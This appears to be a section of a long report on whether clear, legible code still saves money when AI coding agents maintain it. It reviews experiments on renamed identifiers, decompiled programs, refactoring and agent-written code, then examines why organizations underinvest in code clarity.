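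The investor Tunguz expected language models to remove complicated pipelines, but found while building internal tools that most of the surrounding work remained. Reducing the token bill meant replacing some of the model's reasoning with ordinary code. This is one person's experience, but it is the reverse of what happened at Translate and Tesla, where networks replaced hand-written code.

### Tasks with no readable alternative

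For some tasks, nobody has managed to write rules that work well. Dean's slides, *Deep Learning to Solve Challenging Problems*, give image recognition error rates of 26% in 2011 and 3% in 2016, compared with 5% for people. Karpathy notes that the older systems combined features designed by engineers with a little machine learning, so even they were not fully hand-written. According to Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, the Cyc project encoded millions of facts by hand but made little progress toward machines that learn for themselves. Robots that work in kitchens or on roads are also hard to program by hand, because programmers would have to anticipate every situation the robots might meet.

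Karpathy says the choice in many fields is between a 90% accurate model that people understand and a 99% accurate model that they don't. On 100,000 photographs, the first would make 10,000 mistakes and the second 1,000. Understanding the model would rarely justify 9,000 extra mistakes unless the second model's mistakes were much more harmful. Karpathy warns that networks can fail silently, for example by adopting biases from their training data, so their mistakes could be more harmful.

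Trencseni observes that operating-system kernels, browsers, games and most business logic still consist of hand-written code. Many systems can also combine hand-written code with trained networks. The billing company could use a network to read the date and total from a scanned invoice, where rules work badly, and the late-fee function to calculate what the customer owes. Ordinary code between them could reject an invoice dated in the future. Sculley and colleagues similarly recommend setting a fixed limit on what a model may do and alerting staff when the model reaches it. Engineers can read and test such a limit without understanding the network, and the limit keeps working after the network is retrained.

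## Whether legible code still pays when AI agents maintain it

Trained networks have replaced only some hand-written programs, and AI agents increasingly maintain the rest. Most of the evidence on what clear code saves comes from people working without agents. An agent can read thousands of lines in the time a person needs for a few dozen. If agents work equally well in clear and tangled code, the yearly saving, s, shrinks to the time saved by people who still read the code. If agents, like people, lose time and make mistakes in tangled code, s could grow, because agents make so many changes. Researchers have tested both possibilities since 2025, nearly always with models that now have stronger successors.

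### Code without meaningful names

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced the names in Python code with meaningless ones and left its behavior unchanged. Four models then summarized what each class was for, and GPT-4o graded the summaries on a scale that the researchers converted to 0 to 100:

| Model | Original names | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 |
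| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 |

One of the programs was the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognized the game when the code had its original names, but without them it only described, line by line, how the code updated a grid. Names mattered much less in programs written for coding contests, where most variables already have names of one or two letters. Scores on those programs fell by less than 6 points, but Llama's rose slightly.

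A stronger model could recover some of what GPT-4o lost, because the rules of Minesweeper are still in the code. But no model can recover facts that appeared only in the names, such as the meaning of customer type 2 in the late-fee example.

Names also help models in a way unrelated to legibility. Le and colleagues asked models to predict a program's output, which doesn't depend on names. On the more complicated classes, GPT-4o's success still fell from 76.6% to 70.2% when neutral placeholders replaced the names. Memorization explains part of this, as familiar names apparently led the model to recall programs from its training data. When the researchers changed the inputs of contest programs, GPT-4o gave the answer to the old inputs in 13 cases with the original names, but in only two with misleading names.

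Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, found a similar effect in whole projects. They took projects from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from well-known open-source software, and replaced each project's own vocabulary throughout, so that "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". The agents' commands still worked because a translator converted the new names back before each command ran.

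| Model | Bugs fixed with original names | Bugs fixed with new names | Increase in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 162% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 108% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 218% |

Renaming did more harm than reordering the code or rewriting the parts near the bug. But the models had already been exposed to this software. In more than 65% of the tasks, they could produce details of the bug or its solution that they had not been given. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 110 issues reported after GPT-5.4-mini's release, making all their changes at once. The model solved 19 issues on the original code and 19 on the changed code, but used 22% more input tokens on the changed code.

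Nineteen successes are too few to rule out a modest loss. Still, the contrast suggests the bigger drop came largely because the models no longer recognized the code. No model has memorized a company's private billing program, so 22% is a better guide than 162% to what good names might save there. Even 22% may be too high, because the models probably knew some of the projects the new issues came from.

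A wrong name may be worse than a meaningless one. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. It also cites research by Wang and colleagues in which misleading names reduced older models' performance more than random strings did. If the billing company reassigns type 2 from charities to schools and nobody renames the constant `CHARITY`, an agent may repeat the mistake in every new function it writes. Keeping names accurate therefore remains part of the cost of legible code when agents maintain it.

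### Programs without source code

Companies often distribute programs only in compiled form. A decompiler can turn that back into something like source code, but usually without the original comments and most of the names. If AI understands decompiled code as well as the original, then readable source code gives it little benefit.

In *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), Doria, De Rosa and colleagues gave nine models two small compiled programs that 48 people had already analyzed. Each program had seven points to discover, such as how it encrypted its files.

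| | First program | Second program | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten best human analysts | 6.7 | 5.5 | 75 and 47 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 | about 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 | about 11 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 | about 11 minutes |

(The models' times are averages over all three.) The other six models did much worse, and two of them found nothing in the first program.

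The researchers then let the models read the original source code instead. The average score across all nine rose by 0.8 points on the first program and 0.6 on the second. For the three leading commercial models, the change was not statistically significant. GPT-5.5 Pro was already within 0.2 points of the maximum on the first program and could hardly improve, so this is weak evidence that the best models don't need source code. Doria and colleagues also found that agents with richer code retrieved less of it and understood just as much. Clear source code may therefore have saved the leading models work without raising their scores.

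Larger programs are harder. In a sample of 4,000 real programs, the decompiled code exceeded a model's million-token limit in 2% to 39% of cases, depending on the type of program. Models also struggle with deliberately obfuscated programs, and *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) notes that many studies leave them out for this reason. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026), which covered 175,864 obfuscated functions, found that models restored names best when they could see the surrounding class and the functions directly connected by calls. Models can thus partly infer what a piece of code means from how the program uses it, though the study warns against expecting them to do the whole job unaided.

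These experiments test whether a model can discover what a program does, but not the reasons for its rules, which compiled code doesn't record.

### Refactoring healthy and unhealthy code

Understanding code is only the first step in changing it. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, asked six models to refactor Python programs that people had written for coding contests. Each had 60 to 120 lines and at least one code smell. Half were "healthy", which the researchers defined as a Code Health score of 9 or more. Contest programs come with tests, so the researchers could check whether each program still gave the right answers.

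Five mid-sized models refactored all 5,000 programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cost more to run, refactored 1,000 of them by itself and the same 1,000 as part of the coding agent Claude Code:

| Model | Healthy programs that still worked | Unhealthy programs that still worked | Reduction in failures on healthy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 46.5% | 37.2% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 | 55.7% | 40.6% | 25% |
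| GLM-4 | 60.1% | 50.0% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.1% | 53.0% | 24% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 80.7% | 72.2% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 84.0% | 17% (not significant) |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2% | 94.8% | 27% (not significant) |

The gap in failure rates between healthy and unhealthy code is 9 to 15 percentage points for mid-sized models and 1 to 3 for stronger ones, but an agent that breaks only one program in twenty can't have a 10-point gap. Claude Code failed less often on healthy code by about the same proportion as the mid-sized models did. It broke 19 healthy programs and 26 unhealthy ones, though, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit of healthy code disappears in stronger models or only shrinks along with their failures.

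Claude Code also broke few programs partly because it changed little. It mostly renamed variables and tidied the layout, and more than 60% of the programs that still worked had the same Code Health score afterwards.

Code Health is a poor guide to whether refactoring a single file will fail. Borg and colleagues tried to predict these failures from the file's Code Health score, its length and a measure of the model's own uncertainty. Code Health was the most useful of the three, but the predictions were only slightly better than guesses. Contest programs also differ from commercial ones, since the people who write them care about speed and expect never to see the code again. Two of the study's four researchers work at CodeScene.

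### Clean and messy versions of the same program

Healthy contest programs may also solve easier problems, and the same doubt applies to *Code Red*. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) avoided it by comparing two versions of the same program. They work at SonarSource, which sells SonarQube.

The experiment used six pairs of codebases, each with 26,000 to 137,000 lines. For three pairs, AI agents took a clean codebase and made it messy by copying logic, merging small functions into long ones and adding dead code. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy codebase by fixing the problems that SonarQube reported. Both versions in each pair had to behave the same way in tests. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then carried out 33 programming tasks ten times on each version, or 660 runs. The agent had to find the files to change because the task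 descriptions didn't list them.

| | Clean version compared with messy version |
|---|---|
| Hidden tests passed | 91.3% against 92.1% |
| Input tokens | 7.1% fewer |
| Output tokens | 8.5% fewer |
| Returns to files already edited | 34% fewer |

The agent succeeded equally often in both versions, but in the messy one it seemed less sure of its edits and rechecked them more often.

Most of the saving came from tasks involving several parts of a program, where the agent used 10.7% fewer input tokens on the clean version. In tasks centered on one very complicated function or class, it used 1.8% more. Two examples help explain the difference. In BCEL, a library for working with compiled Java programs, the clean-up replaced two functions of several hundred lines each with short ones that called about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and used 35% fewer tokens.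 In Genie, a system for launching computing jobs, the clean-up added helpers around the central logic but left that logic as it was. The agent had more places to read and used 8% more tokens. Nedelcu's complaint about splitting functions into small pieces seems to apply to AI agents as well.

The overall token saving is less certain than it looks in the table. Six tasks were controls, in parts of the code that were the same in both versions, and the agent still used 3.8% more tokens on the "clean" side, so a difference of a few percent can be noise. Among the other 27 tasks, the agent used fewer tokens on the clean version in 16 and more in 11. If cleanliness made no difference, a split at least that favorable to clean code would still occur about 22% of the time. The drop in how often the agent went back to files it had edited is more convincing, because it occurred in all six pairs.

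Comments added to the agent's token use. One clean codebase had about 8,200 more lines of comments than its messy twin, and the agent used 1% more tokens on it. Trivedi and Schmitt then removed redundant comments, such as those that merely paraphrase the next line, and otherwise made the comments in the two versions match. The clean version now needed 18% fewer tokens, or 13% fewer after they allowed for the shorter files. This result comes from only five runs of each task, but it makes sense, because an agent uses tokens on an obvious comment every time it opens the file, while a person skips it.

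### Building on code that agents wrote

In Shore's cost model, the gain from agents disappears if their code is harder to maintain. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested whether it is, at least when other agents do the maintenance. They started with 1,377 real changes to open-source projects and proceeded in three steps:

1. They emptied the functions that each change would affect, leaving only the names and inputs.
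2. An agent wrote the missing code, which had to pass the project's existing tests.
3. The same model then attempted the real change twice, once starting from the agent's code and once from the original human code.

The researchers did this with four models and four collections of tasks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the model succeeded less often on agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on the collection with the longest changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 3 to 8 points worse on three collections and 6 points better on the fourth, where the comparison covered only 16 tasks and the improvement amounts to one task. GPT-5 did slightly better on agent-written code in two collections. Success rates fell most on refactoring tasks, by an average of 8 points, and least on bug fixes, by 4.

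Changes in how the program checked its inputs or handled errors were among the few things that explained the gap. The complexity and length of the agent's original code did not explain it. Suppose the original late-fee function stops with an error if an invoice has no date, and an agent's version returns a fee of zero instead. The two versions are equally easy to read and can pass the same tests. But if the company later adds a feature that uses the error to find faulty invoices, the feature will work only with the original. A team that relied on Code Health or SonarQube to judge its agents' work would miss this kind of problem.

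The comparison is probably biased toward human code, because the tests for the second change came from the original project, whose developers wrote them for the human version. The models may also have seen that version in training, as Chen and colleagues' results suggest. Some of the agents' code may therefore have differed from the original without being harder to maintain. But agents often work on established projects with existing tests and users, where such differences can themselves cause problems.

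Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, followed agents over more steps. Each of 15 models wrote 36 programs and extended them as new requirements arrived, three to eight times in all. At each step the agent had its earlier code but no memory of writing it. To measure how the code aged, the researchers gave every function a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

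"Erosion" is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has ten 9-line functions, each with a complexity of 4, and one 100-line function with a complexity of 20. Each small function weighs 12 and the large one weighs 200, so erosion is 200 / 320, or 63%.

The agents' code averaged 68%, compared with 34% for 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' programs and in 53% of the GitHub projects. The agents tended to add each new feature to a function that was already long. In one command-line program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240. Meanwhile, the average cost of a step more than doubled, and the share of steps in which even the core features worked fell from 65% to 36%. GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, got 14.8% of the steps entirely right.

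The comparison with GitHub exaggerates the difference in speed, because one step adds a whole feature while a commit on GitHub may change only a few lines. The decline also does not prove that eroded code caused the failures, because later steps involve larger programs with more requirements, and a mistake in an early step counts against every later step.

A second experiment tested this more directly. The researchers told three GPT models to avoid redundant and over-engineered code. Erosion fell by 34 to 58%, though the code generally kept getting worse as the agents extended it. The success rate stayed the same for one model and fell for the other two, from 14.8% to 9.2% of steps for GPT-5.5, whereas it should have risen if erosion had been causing the failures. The cost per step rose by about 12%, averaged over this instruction and another that asked for a written plan. In the lifetime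 calculation, the instruction added L without a visible s, though eight steps may be too few for the saving to appear.

### When people take over

Patel and colleagues didn't test how well people work with agents' code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence, from a trial with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to a Java web program for finding recipes, about half of them using AI assistants. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned the resulting programs to 75 other developers, who had to extend them without AI.

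The developers who inherited AI-assisted code took about as long as those who inherited code written without AI, and produced code of similar quality. The AI users in the first phase had finished about 31% faster by the median, but they had chosen to use AI and might have differed in other ways. The trial found no sign that people who write code faster with AI leave more work for the next developer.

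The trial is weak evidence about today's agents. The researchers ran it in late 2024, when developers mostly accepted suggestions or asked a chatbot for pieces of code. None of them gave an agent the whole task, so someone had looked at most of the code before handing it over. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase finished it, and a trial of this size could miss a moderate slowdown. Nobody has repeated the trial with large programs that agents wrote by themselves.

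### Writing for people, for agents or for nobody

One of three conclusions engineers draw from the rise of agents is that teams should keep writing code for people, because the same qualities help machines. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, suggested this in April 2025 after noticing that AI tools did better in well-structured code. Trivedi and Schmitt reach a similar conclusion, and Borg and colleagues recommend in their refactoring study either using AI first in healthy code or cleaning up the code before using AI widely. SonarSource and CodeScene sell tools that measure code quality, so they benefit if customers believe this. Their results support it for weaker models, but for stronger ones they show little benefit beyond less rereading and perhaps slightly lower token use.

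Some argue that teams should write code for agents, which in practice differs little from writing it for people. Agents find code by searching for words, so it helps to give each idea a distinctive name and use it everywhere. They remember nothing from earlier sessions, so someone has to write down what colleagues would otherwise tell each other. The main conflict is over comments that explain the obvious, which help beginners but use up tokens. A comment saying that the fee cap comes from the contracts is useful to both people and agents.

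The most radical view is that people can stop reading code, as some of the engineers Nedelcu heard claim to have done already. The best evidence for this view is that Sonnet 4.6 did as well in messy code as in clean code and that GPT-5.5 Pro understood programs without their source. The results of *SlopCodeBench*, in which agents extended their own code, count against it, at least for the models of spring 2026.

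Which view is right for a team depends on where its savings come from. Some need only good structure, while others need a person who understands the program:

| Saving | What it depends on | If people stop reading the code |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the code to change | Names and structure | Remains, as lower token use |
| Changing it without breaking it | Structure and tests | Remains, if agents break clear code less often |
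| Checking an agent's change | A person's understanding | Disappears |
| Diagnosing a fault that agents can't find | A person's understanding | Disappears |
| Noticing that a business rule is wrong | A person's understanding of the rules | Remains only if the rules are readable somewhere else |

By a rough calculation, the saving in review time is much larger than the saving in tokens. The most expensive model in *SlopCodeBench*, Claude Opus 4.6, cost $3.17 per step, so a 7.1% saving from clean code would be about 23 cents. Suppose a developer spends 30 minutes reviewing the change, and clear code makes the review 10% faster, the same saving assumed earlier for people who change code. At $1,000 for an eight-hour day, the three minutes saved are worth $6.25, about 28 times the token saving.

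Suppose also that an agent does most of a clean-up, so that it takes two developer-days, or $2,000. With a 10% discount rate and a 10% yearly chance of scrapping the program, the clean-up has to save $444 a year to break even. That requires about 70 changes a year to the cleaned-up code if people review every change, or about 2,000 changes if nobody reviews them. Token savings alone will therefore rarely justify a clean-up, except in code that agents change several times a day.

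Preventing failures could matter more than saving tokens. If clear code prevents a mistake in one change out of a hundred, and that mistake would take a developer an hour to repair, it saves $1.25 per change, more than five times the value of the tokens saved. The refactoring study estimated nearly three in a hundred for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the uncertainty range included zero, and Trivedi and Schmitt found no improvement with Sonnet 4.6. For a team that has stopped reviewing changes, measuring whether strong models make fewer mistakes in clear code is therefore more useful than measuring token use.

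A team can test this on its own program by cleaning up one part and having an agent do the same tasks on the original and cleaned-up versions. It will need many runs, because among ten identical runs in Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, the one that used the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the one that used the fewest. Repeating ten tasks ten times on each version would take 200 runs and cost about $630 at $3.17 a run. That many runs would be enough to reveal a large difference in failure rates, but not a difference of one failure per hundred runs.

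## Why organizations underinvest in legibility

Managers keep choosing new features over clean-ups, which may be evidence that clean-ups aren't worth their cost. If clear code saved money, companies that want profits should already be paying for it. Economists call this an argument from revealed preference. It deserves some weight because managers often know more than researchers do about how long a product will last, but it works only if the people who decide can see what tangled code costs, have to bear that cost themselves and weigh the future sensibly.

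### How few people track technical debt

For *Technical Debt tracking* (2018), Martini, Besker and Bosch surveyed 226 people at 15 large Scandinavian software organizations. Only 7.2% of respondents, or about 16 people, tracked technical debt systematically. Another 19% tracked it informally, for example in a spreadsheet. About two-thirds knew the term but didn't track debt at all. Managers seem no more attentive. Tornhill and Borg cite a 2015 study in which only 10% of 1,831 participants said their business manager was actively managing debt.

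Yet Martini's respondents estimated that managing debt took about 25% of development time, even though their organizations mostly didn't track it. The lack of tracking may not be a mistake, since Google found no single metric that predicted where debt hindered its engineers. Low tracking rates show that few companies know how much work their debt causes, but not that they put too little effort into reducing it.

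### Present bias and short tenures

Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Unlike ordinary discounting, it makes people abandon their own plans. In the billing example, the 20-day clean-up saves work worth 22.5 days at a 10% discount rate. Suppose a manager also marks down everything that isn't immediate by 30%. The savings then feel like 15.75 days, so the manager decides not to do the clean-up today. Doing it next quarter looks worthwhile, because the manager marks down the cost as well, to 14 days. But when next quarter arrives, the cost is immediate, and the manager postpones the work again.

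In *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering* (2019), Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues looked for this pattern in 129 people, mostly software professionals. Participants imagined having a spare week on a project, which they could spend building a planned feature or installing a library with a 60% chance of saving work later. For projects of one to ten years, they gave the smallest saving that would make them choose the library. Their answers ranged from 1 to 700 days, and people typically wanted a larger saving for longer projects.

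In an earlier study of 33 Greek developers, the typical discount rate was about 70% for a shift from a one-year project to a two-year one, and about 40% for a shift from four years to five. At 70%, someone who would accept a 10-day saving in a one-year project would want about 20 days in a two-year project. Fagerholm and colleagues repeated the study with a larger group and also found that the rate fell with time. This pattern is typical of present bias, but the choices were hypothetical, and some participants may reasonably have doubted that a long project would run its full course. People who had been responsible for more kinds of work, such as testing and maintenance, discounted the future less, but years of experience made no difference.

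A manager without any present bias may still skip the clean-up if they expect to change jobs. If the manager has a 25% chance of leaving each year and counts only the savings made before leaving, the clean-up is worth 7.9 days to them but 22.5 days to the company. The same applies to developers, though high turnover alone doesn't show that people cut corners because they expect to leave.

### Hidden quality and costs that fall on others

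In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how bad used cars, or "lemons", can drive good ones off the market when buyers can't tell them apart. The same can happen with software. Suppose a clear billing program costs $120,000 to supply and a tangled one $100,000. They look the same in a demonstration, but the clear one is worth $150,000 to a buyer and the tangled one only $110,000, because later changes to it will cost more. If half the programs on sale are clear, a buyer will pay up to $130,000 for either. A supplier then earns $10,000 on a clear program and $30,000 on a tangled one, so suppliers switch to tangled code. As they do, buyers lower their offers, until only tangled programs are sold, at $110,000. Buyers and suppliers would together have gained more from the clear program.

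The argument is strongest for custom software that the buyer will maintain. A company that sells access to a program it runs itself pays the extra maintenance costs of tangled code, so it has a reason to keep the code legible even if customers never see it. Buyers can also protect themselves by inspecting the code or asking for a fixed price on future changes.

A similar problem can occur inside a company. Developers told Besker and colleagues that they knew roughly how much time they lost to technical debt, and one considered 25% reasonable. Their managers were much less aware of it. One called a loss of around 25% "unacceptable" and said they would have acted on it, or at least raised the problem, if they had known.

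In other cases people can see the benefit, but another team receives it. Suppose the billing team could spend 10 days clarifying the interface that other programs use to request a late fee. This would save the billing team 4 days, the website team 5 and the sales department 5. The company would gain 4 days overall, but the billing team would lose 6. Participants in the study by Martini and colleagues said that debt involving several teams took "double" the effort to prioritize, because they had to persuade several managers, who might disagree. Customers, who pay the wrong fees, have even less influence over the billing team's priorities.

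### The capability trap

Work that prevents problems is also easy to overlook. The title of Repenning and Sterman's *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001) comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company. They studied more than a dozen cases of companies trying to improve how they work, in industries such as chemicals, semiconductors and cars, and found that many had fallen into what they call the capability trap.

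Here is how it might catch a software team that has 40 working days a month between its members. The team spends 8 of them tidying code and updating documents, and the other 32 produce one unit of new work each. (The numbers are invented.)

1. The team misses a target, and its manager presses for more features.
2. The developers work later and take fewer breaks. When they run out of hours, they stop tidying.
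3. Output rises at once from 32 units a month to 40, because the code is still as clear as before.
4. The code gradually becomes harder to work with, and each day produces 3% less every month. After eight months, output is down to 31 units, lower than at the start.
5. The team misses its target again, so the manager presses harder.

If the team now resumes its 8 days of tidying, output falls further, to about 25 units, before it recovers. A manager who doesn't expect this drop will probably conclude that tidying doesn't work.

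Managers also misread the early rise in output. Repenning and Sterman imagine a manager whose pressure produces six extra hours of work per person each week. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and four from skipped improvement work. The manager sees only the six hours and concludes that people had been slacking. When output later falls, the manager blames the workers again. The company also promotes people who rescue projects in trouble, and they go on to favor others like themselves.

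The best evidence comes from the chemical company Du Pont. In 1991 it found that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its equipment was available less of the time. A team built a game that let staff experience how planned maintenance raises costs before it lowers them. Plants that had adopted the program by the end of 1993 cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that hadn't. Plants weren't randomly assigned to the program, so better-run ones may have joined first. Unlike pumps, which wear out with use, code usually gets worse when people change it, so the trap should be most severe in software that is changing quickly.

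There are signs of this vicious circle in software. The organizations that Martini and colleagues studied started tracking debt only after it had slowed them down, when removing it had become expensive. One unit of three teams spent 150 hours on a first list of its debt, which left no time to investigate the items in depth. In some teams, managers wouldn't approve the time to make a list. Most of the developers whom Besker and colleagues interviewed blamed time pressure for the new debt they added. In their survey, developers had to add more debt because of existing debt in 24% of reports, but "to a great extent" in only 3%, so the vicious circle was weak or absent in most weeks.

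### Good reasons to invest little

A company may be right to leave its code tangled if it expects to scrap the program soon or is short of cash. If it can borrow only at 30% a year, the savings from the 20-day clean-up are worth 11.25 days instead of 22.5, which is less than the clean-up takes. Shape of Code points out that banks handle the risk of a borrower disappearing by asking for collateral or charging more interest. A young company's high borrowing rate may therefore already reflect its chance of failure, and adding that chance to the calculation separately would count some of the risk twice.

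Launching sooner can be worth more than cleaning up the code first. If each day of delay loses $3,000 in profit, a 20-day clean-up before launch costs $60,000 on top of the work itself, equal to the cost of 60 developer-days at $1,000 a day. This is a reason to postpone the clean-up rather than abandon it, since doing it after launch avoids that loss, though it may still delay new features.

### Telling good reasons from mistakes

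From outside, a sensible decision not to clean up can look just like a mistake. But the explanations predict different behavior over time:

| Explanation | What an observer should see |
|---|---|
| Clean-ups don't pay | Similar companies that tidy more do no better |
| Launching first matters more | The company cleans up soon after launch |
| Present bias | People schedule clean-ups and keep postponing them, though nothing else has changed |
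| Short tenures | People who expect to stay tidy more |
| Hidden quality | Companies keep the code they maintain themselves cleaner than the code they sell |
| Costs that fall on others | Teams neglect mainly the parts that other teams depend on |
| Capability trap | Output rises when tidying stops, then falls below its old level |

We can also calculate the discount rate that would justify a decision. In the earlier example of three untidy files, cleaning up the invoice file took 40 hours and saved 60 hours a year. With a 10% yearly chance of scrapping the program, skipping that work makes sense only at a discount rate above 125%. Few companies face such a rate, so a manager who skips the cleanup is probably making a mistake, responding to personal incentives or doubting the estimated saving. That doubt is often reasonable because such estimates are so uncertain. Martini and colleagues found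 that managers wanted better evidence before approving an expensive refactoring.

Some underinvestment is almost certainly a mistake. Repenning and Sterman report that a team at a British Petroleum refinery in Ohio took two weeks and $5,000 to stop the plant from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Team members had known how to do it for eight years but had believed they had no time or resources for improvements. No plausible discount rate could justify that wait. There is no comparable survey of cheap, neglected repairs in software, so nobody can say how much of the neglect there is a mistake.

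### Misjudging what AI saves

People can also misjudge how much time their tools save them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers carried out 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

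The slowdown found in the original trial is out of date. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges include zero, but the true savings were probably larger, because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. Tools have improved a lot since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. That pilot covered a single task, making a training script run faster.

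The gap between developers' perceived and measured productivity may have persisted after the slowdown ended, but developers' expectations still have some value. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the second experiment and estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers had predicted a large gain, compared with 6% overall.

None of these experiments measured how hard the resulting code was to maintain. Some developers told METR that their code quality, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI. A manager who looks only at how quickly developers finish each task would miss that difference. Developers' beliefs about how much time clean code saves them are also mostly impressions, so they warrant the same caution.

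### Counting what AI produces

Companies that want to know whether AI is paying off may rely on things that are easy to count, such as lines of code or pull requests (sets of changes that a developer submits for review). Shore advises against both because AI tends to write more code than necessary and a pull request can contain ten lines or ten thousand. He also cites Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

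Targets based on lines of code could easily discourage clean-ups. A developer who replaces two copies of the late-fee rules with a single function would score lower than the one who pasted the second copy into the website. Deleting the obsolete Power Peg code would likewise have made Knight Capital's programmers look less productive.

The best 2026 evidence on output comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output rose by less. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Part of the work had moved from writing code to checking it. Platformer describes a similar result from the software company Workday, whose study of employees found that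 extra time reviewing AI-generated content offset much of the time they reported saving.

A company that counted only the code its developers wrote would therefore overestimate its gain from AI. But neither result shows that output targets cause developers to do less maintenance. To test that, researchers would need to compare similar teams with and without such targets, and measure how much time each team spends cleaning up code and how long its later changes take.
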